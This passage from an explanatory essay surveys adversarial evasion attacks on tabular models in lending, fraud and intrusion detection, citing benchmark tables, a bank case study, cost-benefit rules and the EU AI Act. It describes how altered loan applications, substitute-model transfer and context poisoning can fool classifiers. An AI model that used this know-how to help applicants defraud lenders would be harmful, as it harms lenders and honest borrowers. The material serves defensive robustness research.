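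That doesn't make trees safe. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA against a random forest, XGBoost, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. On trees, CAA has to rely on its genetic search. The table gives the share of the critical class that each model caught before and after the attack:

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
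| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

All four did worse under attack than STG, the most robust of the neural networks, on all three datasets.

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are foundation models. Their developers train them once, on synthetic tables, and a lender then gives the model a set of labeled rows, called the context, together with the row it wants classified. The lender doesn't have to train anything, but neither does an attacker who wants a substitute to practise on. Djilani and colleagues therefore also tested transfer, which means altering rows to fool one model and then submitting them to another. These are some of their results on the credit data:

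| Model used to make the altered rows | Defaulters caught by the forest | Defaulters caught by XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| The target itself | 27.5% | 10.3% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| TabICL | 34.8% | 36.8% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% |

Rows made to fool VIME, a neural network, worked better on the forest than rows made to fool the forest itself. Rows made to fool STG hardly worked on either target. The best substitute also changes with the data. On the intensive care data, TabICL was the best substitute for attacking XGBoost, but TabNet was much better for attacking the forest. An outsider with one chance to submit a row can't easily tell which substitute to use.

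An attacker who knows the type of model may also need the data it uses as context. Without an attack, the lender's model caught 59.6% of defaulters. When the attacker had TabPFNv2 and the lender's exact context, the model caught 9.2%. It caught 32.6% when the attacker had a different sample of the same loan data, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the context. On the intensive-care data, however, a tenth of the context was nearly as useful to the attacker as all of it.

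Changing the context can also help defend these models. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with altered ones that kept their correct labels, without changing the model's weights. TabPFNv2 then caught 41.2% of defaulters under attack, up from 9.0%, and did no worse on unaltered applications.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that foundation models with nearly the same accuracy can reach their predictions in different ways. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the context rows it finds most relevant. TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL, behaves more as if it compared each new row with the average of each class. Each method has its own weak points, so a test of one foundation model may be a poor guide to another. The researchers exploited some of these weaknesses by changing the context, for example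 by putting false labels on the rows that TabPFNv2 relies on most. An applicant couldn't normally change those labels, and doing so would be closer to poisoning than to evasion.

### What an outsider can see and change

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI and asked what access third parties have to their systems. Only 4.1% reported enough access for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. The survey also asked how many queries a third party could make:

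| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

In its standard setting, MOEVA tries 10,000 altered rows, which would be possible against between 17% and 24% of these systems. About 29% allow at least 100 queries, enough for some of the attacks that need fewer queries.

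Fewer than 5% of the respondents worked in finance or insurance, so lenders may differ a lot from this sample. The questionnaire also grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with third parties. A bank's existing customers could therefore have access that these percentages leave out.

Each query to a lender's model may be a real loan application. P's earlier search for the smallest successful change took four applications, each with a different income. Black-box attacks usually take many more queries, but a lender that keeps old applications could still notice that P's income changes each time.

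In fraud detection, the attacker doesn't control all the features directly, because models often add features computed from past activity, as Melo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Suppose a stolen card has been used for nine payments averaging $40. A tenth payment of $500 would raise the average to $86, but a payment of $200 would raise it only to $56. An attack that lowered the amount to $200 but left the average at $86 would produce a row that the payment system could never create. Melo and colleagues therefore carry each change in the raw payment through to the computed features before training the model on it.

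Outsiders have even less information when they attack network monitoring systems. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) observe that outsiders cannot normally see the detector's output, so they can't use it to guide a search for changes that evade detection. They can still make changes without feedback, with inconsistent results, or attack a substitute model trained on similar data.

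### Checks around the model

A lender can make attacks harder without changing its model. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system stop accepting inputs and revealing its responses after several suspicious attempts. If the lender allowed one application a month, P's four applications would take at least three months. But this limit doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the row on a substitute model and applies once. Checking the stated income against a payslip or tax record would work against both kinds of attack, if the documents are genuine.

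An attack that worked on an older version of a model can also fail after retraining. Experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that regular retraining can reduce the success of gradient attacks even when the new training data contain no adversarial examples. Test results also describe one version of the model and may be out of date after the next update.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should start with measures like these. Models trained to resist attacks usually make more errors on ordinary inputs, and the company pays for those errors even if nobody attacks. They assume, pessimistically, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked rows wrong only as often as other rows. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using when

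loss of accuracy < share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the ordinary model

If 1% of inputs are attacks and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

In TabularBench, adversarial training reduced TabTransformer's accuracy on credit data from 63.3% to 59.0%. By this rule, the training would be worthwhile only if more than about 7% of applications were attacks. But if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about 0.7%. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ this much. An honest borrower approved by mistake may repay some of the money, while a fraudster may have moved it where the lender can't recover it.

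One recommendation is to estimate how common attacks are by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. If a lender checked 300 decisions and found no manipulation, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions involved any. If the rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no manipulated applications only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works only if the staff would recognise a manipulated application.

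### An overdraft system at a Luxembourg bank

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, attacked a model already in use at BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. The bank uses it to decide whether to allow payments that would overdraw a customer's account. The system approves safe requests automatically. If it recommends a refusal, an employee reviews the case and can overrule it.

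This review protects good customers from wrongful refusals, but it does little to stop an attacker who wants an approval. Nobody reviews an overdraft when it is approved, so the bank learns of a mistake only when the customer fails to repay.

The model was a random forest of 500 trees with 46 features, and it was 80% accurate on the test data. An attacker could change 16 of the features. The other 30 were out of reach, for example because the bank controlled them or computed them from past data. Ghamizi and colleagues first tried three existing attacks on requests that the model classified correctly:

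| Attack | Wrong prediction | Wrong prediction and feasible row | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack adapted from Papernot and others | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD on a substitute neural network | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| C&W on a substitute neural network | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

None of the attacks produced a request that could exist. The tree attack's average change is larger than √46, or about 6.8, which is the greatest possible distance between two rows if all 46 features range from 0 to 1. The attack must therefore have pushed some features outside their normal range, unless the distance was measured on another scale.

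They then built their own attack, CoEvA2, a genetic search that uses the model's scores. It only starts from overdrafts that the model correctly refused, and it tries to minimise

2 × probability of the correct class + L2 distance + 100 / amount + 1,000 × constraint violations

with each part suitably scaled. The largest weight is on producing a feasible request, and the next largest on getting as much money as possible. Staying close to the original request counts least. This is much nearer to what a dishonest customer would want than an untargeted attack is.

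For 338 of the 4,000 refused overdrafts in the sample (8.45%), CoEvA2 found feasible requests that the model wrongly approved. The bank's exposure depends on this number of vulnerable overdrafts. Ghamizi and colleagues also report about 13,000 successful examples in total, but that comes to roughly 38 versions of each vulnerable overdraft, close to the 40 candidates that the search keeps at a time.

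An outsider also couldn't run this search on the live system. It scores 400,000 candidates for one overdraft (40 in each of 10,000 generations), and the bank's system had processed only slightly more requests than that from all its customers in 30 months. An attacker would need inside access or a good substitute model, and the experiment didn't measure how well CoEvA2's results transfer from a substitute. The experiment shows that feasible attacks exist, but not how many of them an outsider could find. The study's abstract still describes the risk to the bank as high.

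After the researchers retrained the forest on the successful examples, the same attack failed under similar conditions. This is good evidence that retraining fixed the weaknesses CoEvA2 had found, though a different search might find others.

### The benchmark's advice at the same bank

Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, went back to BGL BNP Paribas with the methods used in TabularBench. The new dataset had 1,093,587 rows, labeled as accepted or rejected, and the attack, CAA, altered only rejected ones. Simonetto tested the five neural networks from the benchmark, not a random forest. The table gives the share of rejected rows that each network classified correctly before and after the attack:

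| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3% → 43.3% | 75.8% → 75.5% | 77.4% → 74.8% |
| STG | 73.4% → 73.0% | 77.5% → 77.4% | 39.2% → 39.2% |
| TabNet | 78.3% → 26.2% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| TabTransformer | 23.6% → 19.2% | 13.6% → 10.5% | 72.5% → 70.2% |
| VIME | 73.9% → 8.1% | 72.7% → 1.2% | 74.3% → 31.9% |

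Some of the benchmark's findings on public credit data also held on the bank's data. STG was the most robust network with standard training on both, and adversarial training ruined TabNet on both. But RLN, which had the lowest robust accuracy of the five networks on the public data, had the second highest on the bank's. Adversarial training made STG much worse and TabTransformer much better on the public data, but had the opposite effects on the bank's.

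Simonetto also found that two of the benchmark's general conclusions about defences didn't hold for every network. Synthetic data helped VIME, for example, but halved STG's result. On public loans, TabTransformer with adversarial training did best among the networks trained without synthetic data, but a bank that had chosen it for that reason would have had a model that missed most of the rows it should reject. The benchmark is useful for deciding which models and defences to try, but the bank has to repeat the test on its own data before choosing one.

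It may also have to repeat the test fairly often. BGL BNP Paribas estimates that, without supervision, changes in its data would degrade a system enough to require complete re-engineering every year.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) brought together researchers from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton to compare academic attacks with real ones. They say there is abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning models, and their supporting material includes screenshots of 100 phishing pages they describe as evasive. According to elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, Apruzzese's group found no concrete evidence of a real attack that used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

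Cases outside network security are also rare. Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks on machine learning, mostly in a public list kept by MITRE, a US non-profit, and selected eight to examine. None involved lending or card payments, and many were demonstrations by researchers. In one of the more serious cases, people took apart an antivirus product that ran on customers' own computers and learned how to make malware look harmless to it. Raff and colleagues think a more robust model was one of the few good remedies in that case, because anyone could get a copy of the product and study it. A lender's model normally stays on the lender's own servers.

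Even sceptics such as Raff and colleagues call black-box evasion realistic. They classify white-box evasion as impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options.

A lender probably can't conclude much from the lack of reported cases. If P lies about income, gets the loan and defaults, the lender records a default, just as it would if the model had misjudged an honest applicant. The Luxembourg bank's model was wrong about roughly 25,000 of its 125,000 test requests without any known attack, and a few hundred successful manipulations would be hard to spot among that many errors. A company that discovers an attack might also keep it secret. The absence of reports is better evidence against attacks that would leave obvious traces, such as one customer submitting thousands of applications.

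People can also find effective changes without gradients. P could guess that the toy scorer gives higher scores for more income and less debt, and with a budget of 0.05 this guess produces the same row as FGSM. Random changes from the same perturbation set would work only about 1% of the time, so the hard part is knowing the right direction, which P can work out by common sense. With 46 interacting features, common sense is a weaker guide and a search is more useful.

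*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as someone who tries random nearby changes and keeps the best one. This attacker may need more attempts than one with gradients but can exploit the same errors. Real attackers don't compute gradients, which is a good reason not to use gradient attacks to predict their behavior, but it does little to justify ignoring the errors those attacks find.

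### Upper bound or lower bound

Security researchers often defend white-box tests as a worst case: if an attacker who knows everything can flip 30% of rows, the argument goes, an attacker who knows less can flip at most 30%. This would be right if the test found every row that could be flipped. Let V be the share of correctly classified rows that have at least one adversarial example in the perturbation set. No attacker who stays within that set can flip a larger share of the rows than V, however much they know. But a test with a finite search can miss adversarial examples, so its success rate is only a lower bound on V:

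| Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|
| An attack flips 30% of the rows | V is at least 30% |
| An attack flips none of the rows | V could be anything from 0% to 100% |
| A proof rules out any flip for 60% of the rows | V is at most 40% |

The random forest in the transfer experiments shows that the gap can matter in practice. The forest caught 27.5% of defaulters when attacked directly, but only 6.5% when given rows made to fool VIME, which required no access to the forest. A lender who tested only the direct attack might therefore have underestimated the risk. The direct attack was weaker, presumably because it had no gradients to follow on a forest and its search stopped too soon.

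Djilani and colleagues describe their white-box results as an upper bound on what their defence can do. That is correct for the worst case, since a better attack could only lower the measured robustness. They also expect the defence to do better against attackers with less access. This is plausible for many attackers, but the forest is a reason not to assume it.

The same problem affects a recent defence for intrusion detectors. In *A No-Defense Defense*, elShehaby and Matrawy trained about 2,200 versions of a neural network and found that small ones resisted FGSM, BIM and PGD best. With a budget of 0.5, these attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, compared with more than 50% against deeper, adversarially trained networks. They argue that a defence that works against such a powerful attacker should be even more valuable against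 a realistic one.

Part of their explanation undermines this argument. They attribute some of the benefit to ReLU, a common component of neural networks that outputs zero for any negative input. Its gradient is also zero there, which can leave an attack without a direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns about this problem. It examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and bypassed seven. A defence that hides gradients may still leave many adversarial examples for a random or genetic search to find. The small network may really be more robust, but showing this would require attacks that don't use gradients.

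These bounds also depend on the perturbation set. If a test allowed income to change by only 5%, neither the success rate nor V limits what an applicant can do by adding 50% to their income. Including infeasible rows in the set inflates V.

For a lender, a high attack success rate on feasible rows is a reason to investigate, because each success is a specific error that somebody might find. A low rate is reassuring only if several kinds of attack, including transferred ones, have failed.

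### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. Article 15 doesn't specify a test, an attack budget or a maximum success rate, and the European Commission is supposed to encourage the later development of benchmarks. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to credit scoring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

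The article applies to the whole system, so input checks and limits on applications could count towards compliance alongside a more robust model. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A rival who tampers with someone else's credit file seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether P does, since the lender invited P to apply.

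In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk in 2011, telling banks to test how a model behaves over a range of inputs, identify the conditions in which it becomes unreliable, and have people who didn't build the model review it. A bank could use adversarial attacks for some of this work, but the guidance doesn't mention them. Like Article 15, it sets no attack success rate above which a model fails.
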